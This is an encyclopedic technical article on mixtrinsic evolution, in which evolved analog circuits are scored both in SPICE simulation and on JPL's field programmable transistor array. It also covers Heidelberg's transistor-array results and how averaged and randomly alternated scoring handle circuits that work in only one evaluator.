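# Mixtrinsic evolution: scoring evolved circuits both in a simulator and on a chip

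## Evolving circuits in a simulator and on a transistor chip

Mixtrinsic evolution is a method of designing electronic circuits by computer. A program keeps a population of candidate circuits, scores them, drops the poor ones and breeds variations on the rest. The score, or fitness, comes partly from a software simulation and partly from measurements on a physical chip. The aim is a circuit that works in both, because one evolved only in simulation may fail on the chip, and vice versa. The method was developed at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena, California, where a group under Adrian Stoica was building chips for evolutionary experiments. The group eventually wanted to use this work on long-lived spacecraft, whose electronics age, drift with temperature and take radiation damage, so engineers no longer have an accurate model of them after launch.

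The idea dates from July 1999, when NASA recorded it as New Technology Report NPO 20733, an invention disclosure. Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen (2000) presented it in *Mixtrinsic Evolution* at the International Conference on Evolvable Systems in Edinburgh in April 2000. A NASA Tech Brief followed in August 2002. Its abstract, Mobility Engineering's *Mixtrinsic Evolutionary Synthesis of Electronic Circuits* (2002), explains that the method is called mixtrinsic because it mixes extrinsic evolution, which uses simulation, with intrinsic evolution, which uses hardware. Earlier work had used one or the other.

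### One generation, step by step

An ordinary genetic algorithm evolves the circuits. In the conference tutorial *Evolvable Hardware for Autonomous Systems*, Stoica (2005) works through one generation with the JPL group's typical settings.

The program begins with 512 random strings of 24 bits, called chromosomes. Each bit sets one switch on the chip. A 1 closes the switch, which connects two points of the circuit, and a 0 opens it. A chromosome is a complete wiring plan, though a random one will usually do nothing useful. The program then converts each chromosome into either a circuit description for a simulator or a set of control bits to load into the chip. It applies a test signal, such as an input voltage that rises from zero to five volts, and records the output at 30 points during the test.

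Fitness measures how far those readings lie from the target. In one version that Stoica gives, it is minus a weighted sum of the errors,

F = −Σ wᵢ |Rᵢ − Tᵢ|,

where Rᵢ is the circuit's response at sample i, Tᵢ the target there, and wᵢ a weight by which the designer can stress the parts of the curve that matter most. Another version adds up the squared errors, Σ (Rᵢ − Tᵢ)², and the lowest total wins. The tutorial prints thirteen samples from one candidate whose target is a bell curve peaking at 3 volts. At the peak the candidate reaches only 2.43 volts, which adds 0.33 to its total. The whole total comes to about 3.0, and more than 70% of that arises in the last four samples, where the output falls away too slowly.

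Next the program ranks the population. The best 10% (the elite) pass unchanged into the next generation. To fill the remaining places, the program chooses parents by tournament, drawing two candidates at random and selecting the fitter one. Each pair of parents has a 70% chance of crossover, in which the program cuts both strings at the same two places and swaps the stretches between the cuts. Finally it flips each bit with a probability of 4%, which on a 24-bit string means roughly one changed switch per offspring. The new population is then tested, and the cycle repeats until a candidate comes close enough to the target or the allotted generations run out.

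Twenty-four switches allow 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, different settings. A run of 100 generations with 512 candidates each tries at most 51,200 of these, or about 0.3%.

The program measures a circuit's output but doesn't examine how the circuit produces it, so a good score shows only that the circuit works under the test conditions. Stoica gives the example of a half-wave rectifier, a circuit that passes one half of an alternating signal and blocks the other. The group evolved it on a later chip with a 2 kilohertz test signal, and it stopped working above 10 kilohertz, a range that the fitness test had never covered.

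### Scoring by simulation and scoring by measurement

In extrinsic evolution the readings come from a simulator, nearly always a version of SPICE, the standard family of circuit simulation programs. SPICE takes in a netlist, a text file with one line for each component, giving its type, its dimensions and the numbered junctions (nodes) it connects. SPICE has an equation relating current to voltage for each type of component. The currents at any node must sum to zero, so the netlist defines a system of equations, which SPICE solves numerically for the voltage at every node. For steady-state behaviour (a DC analysis), it does this once for each input voltage. To follow a circuit through time (a transient analysis), it must also solve differential equations for whatever stores charge, in small time steps.

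Evolving circuits in a simulator doesn't require a chip. JPL tested the layout of its own chip in simulation before anyone fabricated it. But simulation is slow, especially for large circuits. According to Stoica, SPICE's running time grows at a rate between slightly less than the square of the number of nodes and the full square. *Evolvable Hardware*, Stoica's overview of the field, gives the example of an analog-to-digital converter taking 100,000 samples a second. The physical device produces its output in 10 microseconds, while a fast computer running SPICE would need a second, and Stoica calls even that figure over-optimistic. Inaccuracy is a more serious weakness. A simulation contains only the physics that somebody put into its models, and a search that rewards only good readings will readily settle on a simulator-only exploit, a circuit whose good readings depend on an error in the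 model.

Intrinsic evolution loads each candidate into a reconfigurable chip and measures it. This can be very fast, and it avoids modelling errors because the circuit is real. But Stoica's 2005 tutorial lists several problems with testing on a chip. A fast test may measure a circuit before it has settled and score aKpassing transient; in one recorded case, the output decayed over about a second. Small capacitances on the chip can also hold charge from the previous candidate, so that the reading depends partly on which circuit was tested before. Stoica adds that the genetic algorithm usually weeds out the transient solutions after some generations. A circuit that scores well because of leftover charge, or some other physical effect that the simulation leaves out, is a chip-only exploit.

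### The transistor array

In the late 1990s, no chip on the market was suitable for intrinsic evolution of analog circuits. Commercial programmable analog chips let the user rearrange only whole amplifiers, and programmable digital chips offered logic gates, which are poor parts for analog circuits. JPL developed a chip that was programmable at the level of single transistors, because analog and digital circuits are both made of them. The chip was called the field programmable transistor array (FPTA), or PTA in the earliest papers.

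Stoica, Keymeulen and colleagues describe the first version in *Evolutionary experiments with a fine-grained reconfigurable architecture*. One cell contains 24 programmable switches and eight transistors, four PMOS and four NMOS. Most modern chips use CMOS technology, which combines these two complementary types. In both types, the voltage on the gate terminal controls the current between the other two terminals, the source and the drain. An NMOS transistor conducts when its gate voltage is sufficiently above its source voltage, and a PMOS transistor conducts when its gate voltage is sufficiently below. The cell stacks the transistors in four layers of two between the positive and negative supply lines, with PMOS above NMOS, much as a human designer would.

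The 24 switches provide only some of the possible connections. Stoica and Salazar-Lazaro explain the choice in *Evolutionary technique for automated synthesis of electronic circuits*, NASA's patent on the array. Most switches offer a sensible path for current from the upper supply to the lower. Some bypass a transistor, some join the gates of two transistors, and four connect a transistor's gate to its own drain, a common way of setting its operating point. With the right switches closed, the cell can form an amplifier, a current mirror (which copies a current from one branch to another), an inverter or a NAND gate.

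Each switch is a T-gate, made of an NMOS and a PMOS transistor connected back to back. Stoica explains this choice in *Toward Evolvable Hardware Chips*, the April 1999 paper on the first chip. The switch had to pass analog signals, and its resistance had to be adjustable over a huge range, including values in between. The drawback is that a closed switch still has a resistance of tens of ohms or more, and an open one still leaks a little current through a resistance of megohms or gigohms.

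Leakage through "open" switches hardly matters in many digital circuits, but it can matter a great deal in an analog CMOS circuit. The gate of a MOS transistor sits on an insulator and draws almost no steady current, so a leak too small to disturb anything else can be enough to set the gate's voltage, which controls whether the transistor conducts. One of the circuits that JPL evolved in simulation had three transistors whose gates were connected to nothing on the schematic. By the rules of circuit design, these transistors should have been useless, but the circuit produced the required curve because "open" switches were still feeding their gates. This would not work with bipolar transistors, the other main family, because a leak of that size does not affect them.

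Stoica and colleagues concluded that the cell is better regarded as a circuit of 32 transistors than as eight transistors joined by 24 switches. (This counts each switch as one transistor. Each T-gate contains two, so the full count would be 56.) They saw this as an advantage, because imperfect switches give the search a wider range of behaviour to use. But a simulation is also most likely to be wrong about the switches. In the 1999 runs, SPICE modelled them as plain resistors with one value for on and another for off, whereas the resistance of a real T-gate changes with voltage. A circuit that relies on how its switches behave may therefore work differently in the simulator and on the chip.

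JPL had the cell made in a 0.5-micron CMOS process through MOSIS, a service that fabricates small batches of chips. Each chip held a single cell with fixed transistor sizes, so only the wiring could evolve. Larger circuits needed several connected cells and a longer chromosome. For two cells, the chromosome was between 52 and 88 bits long, depending on how the group connected them.

From the start, the group used the array for both analog and digital circuits. In 1999 they evolved an analog circuit with a bell-shaped response and a logic inverter, the simplest gate. They did not try larger gates at that stage because their set-up could vary only one input. Stoica later used two cells to evolve circuits for fuzzy logic, which falls somewhere between analog and digital. In these circuits, 1 volt stood for false, 4 volts for true, and the voltages in between for degrees of truth. The average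 error was between 3.6% and 9% for the circuits evolved in simulation and as high as 11.6% for those evolved in hardware.

### The test bench

The group built a test bench around the chip that could send the same chromosome either to a simulator or to the chip itself. Stoica, Klimeck and colleagues (1999) describe the simulation side in *Evolutionary Design of Electronic Devices and Circuits*. PGAPack, a free genetic algorithm package, produced the chromosomes, and interface code wrote them into netlists as voltages. Copies of SPICE 3F5 then simulated the netlists in parallel on a 256-processor Hewlett-Packard supercomputer at the California Institute of Technology. A typical run used 64 processors and took about 20 minutes, compared with two days on a single workstation.

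For the hardware tests, an ordinary PC ran National Instruments' LabView software, which controlled the company's data acquisition boards. Digital lines loaded the 24 bits into the chip, one converter supplied the input voltage, and another read the output. Four chips shared a board, so the group could test four candidates at once. A user could also draw the desired response on a graphics tablet and have the system search for a circuit that matched it. *EHWPack*, by Keymeulen, Klimeck and colleagues, presents the software that combined PGAPack, SPICE and LabView in one package.

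The hardware's designers expected to cut the 20 minutes to about five seconds, but Stoica reported in April 1999 that communication delays in LabView had kept the chip to roughly the speed of the supercomputer. By July, Stoica and colleagues could test 1,000 candidates in 8.25 seconds. The output of the bell-curve circuit began to weaken when the input swept faster than 1,000 times a second, so no chip could reliably test more than about 1,000 such candidates a second.

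Even at 8.25 seconds per thousand circuits, the four chips could have tested every possible setting of a single cell in under two days, without evolution. The same exhaustive search for two cells, with 52 bits, would take more than a million years, so only the larger circuits need a more efficient search than trying every setting. The single cell was useful for comparing the simulator with the chip, switch by switch.

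### The portability problem

The comparison mattered because an evolved circuit may behave differently on a platform other than the one on which it evolved. *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, by Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues, describes this portability problem when circuits are moved from one chip to another, from simulator to chip, and from chip to simulator.

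The JPL group credits Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex with first noticing this problem. Thompson had evolved a circuit directly on a commercial logic chip, and it did not work the same way on another chip of the same type, or even in a different region of the original chip. JPL's array gave more consistent results. In 1999 the group saw no significant differences when they put the same circuit on different chips, though all the chips came from one fabrication lot. Circuits transferred less well between the chip and SPICE, and the bell-curve circuits had problems in both directions.

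## What happened when circuits were evolved on one side and tested on the other

The bell-curve circuits come from a study that Stoica and colleagues presented at a NASA and Defense Department workshop in July 1999. They evolved one set of circuits in SPICE and another on the chip, both for the same target, then tested each set in the other environment. The target was a Gaussian curve relating output current to input voltage, so the current should rise to a peak and then fall as the voltage increases.

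The group had evolved such a circuit before, in a simulation where the wiring stayed fixed and the program chose only the widths and lengths of the transistors. That was easy, but choosing the wiring was much harder, and several architectures failed before the group came up with the transistor array. The new experiment evolved only the wiring.

### The bell-curve circuits

In the simulated runs, populations of 50 to 512 candidates evolved for 50 or 100 generations. Fitness was usually a weighted combination of seven measurements of the curve's shape, but in some runs it was the distance between the candidate's response and the target. Some runs rediscovered the circuit that a human designer would have drawn. Others ended with variants that differed from the human design by two to four switches but gave very similar curves in SPICE.

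Stoica and colleagues also tried switches with intermediate resistances. At the start of each run, a "closed" switch had a resistance of 2 megohms and an "open" one 20 megohms, so each candidate was a blend of several circuits. The program then moved the two values apart, usually over 100 generations, until they reached tens of ohms and tens of gigohms. This made the search about ten times more efficient, but they warned that a circuit that needs half-open switches might be more sensitive to drift.

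The hardware runs used 1,000 candidates per generation and based fitness on the root-mean-square (RMS) error, the square root of the average squared difference from the target. Bell-curve circuits appeared within 20 to 30 generations, or about three to four minutes of testing at 8.25 seconds per generation.

The human design was the only solution in both sets. None of the other circuits the group tested produced the bell curve when moved from SPICE to the chip or from the chip to SPICE. The different fitness measures could explain why the two searches arrived at different circuits, but not why a circuit that worked in one place failed in the other. The simulator and the chip must also have produced different outputs for the same switch settings.

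In the abstract, the group put the result more mildly, writing that evolution in software found several potential solutions but "only a fraction of these proved valid when ported to the hardware", which implies that some did. The two accounts agree if the valid solutions were all the rediscovered human design. The paper does not report how many circuits were tested or how many failed.

Stoica and colleagues say they tested only a "few" of the circuits, and they allow that others may work both in simulation and on the chip. At the speed of the hardware runs, the four chips would have needed under two minutes to test all 12,926 switch settings that differ from the human design by two to four switches. Without such a count, the study shows that the portability problem exists for this cell, but not how common it is. It also doesn't show how well SPICE could have done with a better description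 of the chip, since the simulated switches were plain resistors. The group was still working on more accurate models when the paper came out.

They concluded that only evolution in hardware guarantees a valid solution, meaning a circuit that works on the chip under the test conditions. A year later, in the paper that introduced mixtrinsic evolution, Stoica and colleagues were less satisfied with such circuits. If a circuit works on the chip but fails in simulation, an engineer can't use the simulator to predict how it will behave at another temperature or supply voltage. They called a circuit that works only in a narrow range of conditions a "point design" and wanted designs that work over a whole range.

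### Possible causes of the mismatch

The 2000 paper lists possible causes of failure in the circuit model, the simulator and the test equipment, but it does not trace any failed circuit to a particular cause.

A model may leave things out to save computing time, as the resistor model of the switches did. A separate group at Heidelberg University built its own transistor array, and its measurements give an idea of how much such choices matter. In *Initial Studies of a new VLSI Field Programmable Transistor Array*, Langeheine, Becker and colleagues connected nine inverters in a ring on their chip. An inverter turns a high voltage into a low one and vice versa, so a ring with an odd number of them keeps oscillating, and the frequency gives the delay of a single inverter. The measured delay averaged 8.3 nanoseconds. A simulation that included the switches but not the capacitances calculated from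 the chip's layout gave 4.7 nanoseconds, which is over 40% too low. Including those capacitances raised the figure to 12.2 nanoseconds, over 40% too high, and the group suspected that the layout software had supplied worst-case values.

Researchers who evolved circuits on commercial chips often lacked the information for a good model because the manufacturers' models were proprietary. Even an accurate model goes out of date when temperature or radiation changes the hardware. A circuit can also change after its evaluation, for instance as stored charge slowly drains away.

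Simulations can also fail. SPICE starts from a guess at the voltages and refines it until the values stop changing, but for some circuits they never do. A human designer can often help by supplying better starting values, but an automated run has to simulate thousands of strange circuits without that help. Trefzer (2006) points out in *Evolution of Transistor Circuits*, a doctoral thesis on the Heidelberg array, that a single faulty part can make the simulation of an otherwise promising candidate fail.

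SPICE also needs the initial charge in a circuit. Trefzer gives the example of two transistor gates connected only to each other. No current flows into either gate, so any voltage satisfies the equations, and the simulator can't determine which one the real circuit would have. On the chip, the voltage depends on what happened earlier.

A circuit on the test bench may respond to the way the test proceeds as well as to the input voltages. The clearest demonstration is another Heidelberg paper, *Intrinsic Evolution of Quasi DC Solutions for Transistor Level Analog Electronic Circuits*, by Langeheine, Meier and Schemmel. They evolved logic gates on the chip with three test sequences, using 30 runs for each sequence and gate. In the simplest sequence, one input stayed at a fixed voltage while the other always rose from 0 to 5 volts. The NOR gates evolved with this sequence had a low average error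 when the test repeated the rising sweep. When the voltage fell instead, or came in random order, the errors were so large that most of the circuits were useless. Their outputs must have depended on the order of the test voltages, perhaps because charge remained from one step to the next.

Random ordering during evolution largely removed the effect, especially when the program also swapped the roles of the two inputs at random. But Langeheine, Meier and Schemmel (2003) acknowledge in *Intrinsic Evolution of Analog Electronic Circuits Using a CMOS FPTA Chip* that a random order cannot expose a circuit that drifts over a period longer than the test.

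The measuring instrument can also disturb the circuit by drawing a little current, an effect called loading. Suppose a point in the circuit gets its 3 volts through an open switch with a leakage resistance of 1 gigohm. An instrument with an input resistance of 10 megohms would pull that point down to about 0.03 volts, while a simulation with an ideal probe would still give 3 volts. In the ring experiment, the Heidelberg group placed an extra inverter between the ring and the output so that measuring the oscillation would not change its speed.

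Delays between input and output also distort the result. In the JPL set-up, 30 samples covered an input range of up to 5 volts, or about 0.17 volts per sample. If the recorded output lags by one sample during a rising sweep, the peak of a bell curve appears 0.17 volts too far to the right. A candidate with its peak in the correct place would then score lower than one with its peak at slightly too low a voltage. Signal generators and converters add errors as well. In the Heidelberg gate experiments, imperfect calibration alone could produce an error of around 100 millivolts.

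### Floating gates

JPL's simulated bell-curve circuits had unconnected transistor gates that got their voltage through leaky "open" switches. These are called floating gates, and several of the causes above affect them at once.

The mathematics is short. Suppose that a gate connects to its surroundings only through open switches, with resistances Rᵢ, which lead to points at voltages Vᵢ. The gate itself draws no steady current, so the currents through the switches must cancel:

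Σ (Vᵢ − V_G) / Rᵢ = 0, and therefore V_G = Σ (Vᵢ / Rᵢ) / Σ (1 / Rᵢ).

The gate voltage V_G is an average of the surrounding voltages, weighted by how much each open switch leaks. The 1999 simulations gave every open switch the same resistance, which makes it a plain average. Three open switches leading to 5, 5 and 0 volts would then put the gate at 3.3 volts. On a real chip, the switches leak unequally. If the switch leading to 0 volts leaked ten times as much as each of the other two, the gate would sit at 0.8 volts. An NMOS transistor with its source at 0 volts conducts well with its gate at 3.3 volts and barely, if at all, at 0.8 volts, so the same chromosome would produce a different circuit on the chip than in the simulator.

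The formula also assumes that the voltages have settled, as does the DC analysis that JPL used for the bell curve. A real gate stores charge, and its settling time is roughly the leakage resistance multiplied by the capacitance. If the capacitance were 1 picofarad, a leakage resistance of 1 gigohm would give a settling time of about 1 millisecond, and tens of gigohms would give tens of milliseconds. In the 1999 hardware runs, each set of four candidates had about 33 milliseconds, including loading time, so a gate with a very small leak could still hold some charge from one candidate while the next one was being tested.

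Stoica and colleagues report that some circuits with floating gates looked good during the rapid succession of tests in an evolutionary run but performed less well when tested alone with steady inputs. Such a circuit can give one result in SPICE, another in a fast run on the chip, and a third on the same chip once the circuit has settled.

At Heidelberg, Trefzer found that pairs of gates joined only to each other usually depended on random charge from the chip's previous state. These circuits tended to be unstable, and selection probably removed most of them. The rest are awkward to simulate. An engineer can add the chip's whole switching circuitry to the netlist, which often supplies the missing connection, or put a small diode in its place. If a point has no connection at all, the engineer has to guess where to attach it.

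To avoid the problem, Trefzer changed how the program produces new candidates. An ordinary genetic algorithm flips individual connections and can leave loose ends. The new one, the Turtle GA, is named after turtle graphics, in which a cursor draws a picture as it moves. It adds or removes wires step by step until no loose end remains. Crossover usually cuts some wires, and the Turtle GA repairs them in the same way.

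### Results from the Heidelberg array

The Heidelberg chip has 256 cells in a 16-by-16 grid. Each holds one transistor, with PMOS and NMOS alternating in a checkerboard pattern. The program can set each transistor's connections and choose its size from 75 combinations of width and length, whereas in JPL's cell it could change only the wiring. In *Intrinsic Hardware Evolution on the Transistor Level*, Langeheine used the chip to evolve circuits ranging from logic gates to filters and digital-to-analog converters. So a different team tested the portability problem, on a chip made in a 0.6-micron process instead of JPL's 0.5-micron one.

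Moving circuits between chips caused little trouble. For their 2003 paper, Langeheine and colleagues ran evolution 100 times for each of six types of logic gate and measured the results on a second chip. The vast majority, including the most successful, had a similar error there. The group also evolved bell-curve circuits, using output voltage where JPL had used output current. The best of these had errors of about 70 to 120 millivolts on a curve that rises from 1 to 4 volts. Most of the evolved circuits performed equally well on both chips, unlike Thompson's earlier circuit.

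Trefzer repeated the comparison with three chips. Gates evolved on one of them performed equally well on the other two. Comparators, which switch their output when one input voltage passes another, did slightly worse, with an additional error of about 150 to 250 millivolts. Trefzer attributes this to the precise voltage at which a comparator switches. The gates did better partly because their fitness test was easier. It left out inputs between 2 and 3 volts, where a gate changes its output, while the comparator test had extra samples around the switching point.

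The results in simulation were much less favourable. For each of six gate types, Trefzer took the best circuit from each of 50 runs of the Turtle GA and simulated it in SPICE. The netlists contained the transistors and an average resistance for each closed switch, which was 2,310 ohms at a transistor's gate and 330 ohms elsewhere. Between about 50% and 70% of the circuits failed, but at least one of each type worked as well in the DC simulation as on the chip.

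About half of the 50 comparators failed in the DC simulation, and about three quarters failed in the transient simulation. Trefzer had expected the transient results to be worse because the netlists left out the chip's stray capacitances. At least four comparators had similar fitness on the chip and in both simulations, and the best one worked well in all three.

These are much better numbers than any from the 1999 JPL study. However, the sample contains the best circuit of every run, and some runs never produced a good gate, especially for the more complex types, so the percentages are not the failure rate of circuits that worked well on the chip. The Heidelberg results also cover only the move from chip to simulator, so they add nothing to JPL's few circuits for the move from simulator to chip.

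Many circuits failed even though the Turtle GA was designed to avoid floating gates. Trefzer thinks the main reason was that the search often joined two input signals directly instead of passing each through a transistor. The voltage at the junction then depends on the resistance of the switches and on how strongly each source drives its input. Simulating such a circuit raises no error, since every point has a connection, but the result may not match the chip. On the test bench, strong amplifiers held the inputs at their intended voltages. A weaker source in a real device might not manage this, so the circuits could fail there too.

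The amount of detail in the simulation also mattered. One evolved circuit behaved like a comparator on the chip and in a simulation that included the switch resistances, but like an inverter when Trefzer simulated the transistors alone. In preliminary experiments, transistor-only simulations generally failed, although the best NAND, AND and OR gates did work in them. The failure rate therefore depends on the simulation model as well as the circuits, and Trefzer's 50% to 70% might have been lower with a more detailed model. The thesis's most detailed netlists, which include every transistor used for switching and configuration, reproduce the chip most closely, but simulating a large circuit this way could take up to a day.

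## How the two evaluations are mixed into one selection pressure

A more detailed simulation can reduce the portability problem, but it slows down every evaluation. In their 2000 paper, Stoica and colleagues proposed keeping the imperfect simulator and selecting circuits that score well both in simulation and on the chip. A circuit then can't succeed by exploiting something found in only one of them, so evolution should settle on circuits that use only those properties of the chip that the simulation includes.

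Repeating one kind of test would not have the same effect. In their survey *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, Jin and Branke (2005) separate random noise in a fitness score from the error of an approximate model. Averaging n noisy measurements divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n, but it doesn't reduce a model's error, which is systematic. SPICE will produce the same wrong result every time it simulates the same netlist, so a different evaluator is needed to expose the mistake.

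The 2000 paper describes two ways to mix the evaluations. Combined scoring tests every candidate both in the simulator and on the chip, while complementary scoring tests each candidate in only one of them. The usual goal of both methods is to find circuits that behave alike in the simulator and on the chip (matching), though the group also tried rewarding circuits that behave differently (mismatching).

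### Combined scoring

In combined scoring, the program simulates each candidate, measures it on the chip, and merges the two scores:

F = w f_chip + (1 − w) f_sim

Here f_chip and f_sim are the scores from the chip and the simulator, with higher values better, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Stoica and colleagues allow for adjustable weights, but their matching experiments used only the plain average, w = 0.5. In pseudocode:

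```
for each generation:
    for each candidate c:
        f_sim  = score(simulate(c))
        f_chip = score(measure(c))
        F(c)   = w * f_chip + (1 - w) * f_sim
    select and breed according to F
```

The rest of the genetic algorithm stays as it was.

Averaging scores over different conditions predates mixtrinsic evolution by a few years. Horrocks and Khalifa (1996), in *Evolutionary design of analogue electronic circuits; current status*, argued that automated design should work with realistic components, which come in a limited set of values and have unwanted electrical side effects (parasitics). Stoica and colleagues, in JPL's 2004 paper, credit Horrocks with being the first to evolve circuits under many variations of the manufacturing process, in another 1996 paper with Khalifa. Each circuit's fitness was its average score under those variations, which rewards circuits that tolerate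 them. They add that Thompson later did the same with measurements on several chips. Mixtrinsic evolution averages scores from two different kinds of evaluator, a simulator and a chip.

Neither score compares the simulated response with the measured one. Each compares a single response with the target, so the two responses have to be similar only if both are close to it. For RMS errors over the same test points, the relation is exact:

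RMS difference between the two responses ≤ e_sim + e_chip,

where e_sim and e_chip are the errors against the target. Two errors of 0.1 volts guarantee that the responses differ by no more than 0.2 volts RMS. Two errors of 1 volt guarantee very little, even though the scores are equal, because the simulated curve might be too high and the measured one too low. Combined scoring therefore enforces agreement only towards the end of a successful run.

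It can also let through a circuit that does much better in one place than in the other. The following scores are invented for illustration, with 1.0 as a perfect score:

| Candidate | Simulator | Chip | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong simulator-only exploit | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| Mild simulator-only exploit | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Portable circuit | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 |

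Averaging the two scores rejects the strong exploit, but the mild exploit still scores higher than the portable circuit despite working less well on the chip. If the chip's score has weight w, the mild exploit's fitness is 1.0 − 0.3w, which drops below the portable circuit's 0.8 only when w exceeds two thirds. At those weights, a chip-only exploit with the same scores reversed would have a fitness above 0.9, so no single weight rejects both exploits.

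Using the lower of the two scores as the fitness rejects both circuits that work only in the simulator and circuits that work only on the chip. The lower score equals the average minus half the gap between the scores, so this rule penalises disagreement between them. Early in a run, however, it ranks a candidate with scores of 0.2 and 0.9 no higher than one with 0.2 and 0.2, although the first may be much closer to a working circuit. Stoica and colleagues did not test this rule.

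Jin and Branke describe a similar weakness in searches for robust designs. Good and bad deviations cancel in an average, so a design whose performance varies widely can look robust. Some researchers therefore treat the average and the spread as separate objectives and let the designer choose a compromise.

### Complementary scoring

In complementary scoring, each candidate gets one test per generation. The program sends it to the chip with probability P and otherwise to the simulator, then draws again in the next generation:

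```
for each generation:
    for each candidate c, including elites:
        if random() < P:
            F(c) = score(measure(c))
        else:
            F(c) = score(simulate(c))
    select and breed according to F
```

A candidate doesn't have to be tested both in the simulator and on the chip in the same generation, and a new candidate can breed after passing only one of these tests. The candidate or its offspring may face the other test later, if the program reassigns them to it.

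Stoica and colleagues also allow a fixed rule instead of the random draw, and P can change during a run. A run could start with mostly chip tests, for speed, and add more simulations later. The whole population can also switch between the simulator and the chip from one generation to the next, so that all candidates in a generation compete under the same conditions. However, Jin and Branke warn that switching at fixed intervals can make a search oscillate strongly when the model has large errors.

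When a generation uses both evaluators, their scores must also be comparable. Suppose a calibration error lowers every chip score by 0.1. Under combined scoring with a fixed weight, the error lowers every candidate's score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged, but under complementary scoring it favors the candidates that happened to go to the simulator.

Over many draws, a candidate's average score is P f_chip + (1 − P) f_sim, which is the combined formula with P in place of w. A large population contains many similar candidates, so one candidate's good luck offsets another's bad luck. Jin and Branke call this implicit averaging. They cite a proof that noise has no effect on selection if the population is infinite and each candidate's expected number of offspring is proportional to its score (proportional selection). Under those conditions, complementary scoring should favour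 the same circuits as combined scoring.

JPL's usual genetic algorithm meets neither condition. Its populations were finite, and it chose parents by tournament, in which only the order of the scores matters. Against an opponent that scores 0.8, a score of 1.0 is no better than 0.81, and a score of 0.2 is no worse than 0.79.

### How an exploit can survive complementary scoring

In 2004, Stoica and colleagues wrote that reassigning candidates over the generations would eliminate those that perform poorly either in the simulator or on the chip. A simple calculation seems to support this. With P = 0.5, a circuit that works only by exploiting the simulator has an even chance of being assigned to the simulator in each generation. For a single line of descent, with one copy per generation, the chance of this happening five times in a row is (1/2)⁵, or 1/32.

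But a successful candidate usually has several copies. If there are ten, the chance that all of them go to the chip in the same generation is 1 in 1,024, so at least one copy nearly always gets a high score from the simulator and can breed. The candidate's survival then depends on how many offspring the copies scored in the simulator leave.

If we ignore mutation, crossover and elites, selection doesn't work against the strong exploit from the table while it is still rare in a population of portable circuits. With two entrants per tournament, each candidate takes part in two tournaments per generation on average. A copy of the exploit that is sent to the simulator scores 1.0, wins both and leaves two offspring, while a copy sent to the chip scores 0.2 and leaves none. The average is one offspring per copy, so whether the exploit spreads or disappears depends only on chance. Combined scoring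 would remove it almost immediately, because its score of 0.6 would always lose to a portable circuit's 0.8.

Exploits spread faster when tournaments are larger. With k entrants, a lucky copy leaves about k offspring while the exploit is rare, so the number of copies grows on average by a factor of k(1 − P) per generation. Stoica and colleagues list a tournament size of 20 for one of their 1999 hardware runs. At that size, with P = 0.5, a strong exploit that made up 10% of a large population would make up 64% of the next generation and nearly all of the one after. Raising P above 0.95 would prevent this, but a chip-only exploit grows by a factor of kP, so no value of P stops both kinds from spreading when tournaments have more than two entrants.

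This result depends on the exploit outscoring the portable circuits in whichever evaluation suits it better. If it could score only 0.8 in the simulator, as they do, a copy evaluated there would win only its share of tied tournaments and leave one offspring on average, while a copy sent to the chip would still leave none. The number of copies would halve each generation and fall to 1/32 of its starting value after five, as in the simple calculation. A designer can achieve this by capping the score so that any output that is good enough counts as perfect. For a logic gate, the program could give full marks to every output voltage that the next gate would read correctly. The 2000 paper does not give the tournament size for its mixtrinsic runs, so it is unclear how exposed they were to this problem.

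Elites can weaken the protection further if they keep their old scores from one generation to the next. An exploit that once scored 1.0 in the simulator can then stay at the top and produce offspring without ever being tested on the chip. OpenMOLE's *Stochasticity Management*, a guide to calibrating models whose results vary by chance, warns of the same problem, in which the algorithm keeps overvalued solutions and breeds from them.

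Programs often keep old scores to save time. In the speed tests of EHWPack, JPL's software for running these experiments, Keymeulen and colleagues replaced half the population in each generation and counted only the new half as evaluated. Reusing scores does no harm when they all come from SPICE, since a second simulation would give the same result, but complementary scoring requires a fresh test for every survivor. With 30 candidates and 10% elites, that means three extra tests per generation. Sending each elite to the evaluator that did not score it last time would be safer still. The final candidates need testing both in SPICE and on the chip anyway, because each one's latest score comes from only one of them.

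### What each form costs

For N candidates, with t_sim seconds per simulation and t_chip seconds per chip test, the evaluation time per generation is

- N(t_sim + t_chip) for combined scoring, and
- N(P t_chip + (1 − P) t_sim), on average, for complementary scoring.

At P = 0.5, the second is half the first, however long the two tests take. Complementary scoring could therefore test twice as many candidates in the same total testing time. It is unclear whether this would be better, because Jin and Branke report conflicting results on whether a noisy search should use its evaluations for a larger population or for repeated tests of each candidate. One study of a genetic algorithm found that the larger population worked better, while an analysis of an evolution strategy, a related kind of algorithm, found that repeated tests worked better on a simple test function.

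If the chip is faster than the simulator, a higher P saves more time. The table gives seconds per generation for 30 candidates, using two sets of timings from JPL:

| Time per candidate | Combined | Complementary, P = 0.5 | Complementary, P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator 1 s, chip 8.25 ms | 30.2 | 15.1 | 3.2 |
| Simulator 146.5 ms, chip 68 ms | 6.4 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

In the first row, the simulation time is the estimate for an analog-to-digital converter and the chip time comes from the 1999 bell-curve runs, so the two times are for different circuits. The second row uses Keymeulen and colleagues' measurements for bell-curve circuits made from two cells, with SPICE running on one processor. Their electrical test took 6.75 milliseconds per candidate, but loading the chip, recording the data, communication and running the genetic algorithm brought the total to 68 milliseconds.

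Raising P to 0.9 cuts the time to about a tenth of what combined scoring takes in the first row, but only to about a third in the second. With 64 processors and 200 new candidates per generation, SPICE took 6 milliseconds per candidate, which made it more than ten times as fast as the chip with its overheads. A high P would therefore have slowed the search. A high P also makes the simulator a weaker check. At P = 0.9, a single lineage carrying an exploit that works only on the chip has a 59% chance of going unsimulated for five generations.

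Choosing candidates for the slower test by their scores on the faster one might be a better way to save time than choosing at random. Jin and Branke review searches that use a fast approximate model alongside a slower true test. In one comparison, sending the candidates with the best approximate scores to the true test worked better than a random choice. For the first row, this would mean measuring all 30 candidates on the chip and simulating the best five, which takes about 5.2 seconds. If only those five could breed, every parent would have been scored by both tests.

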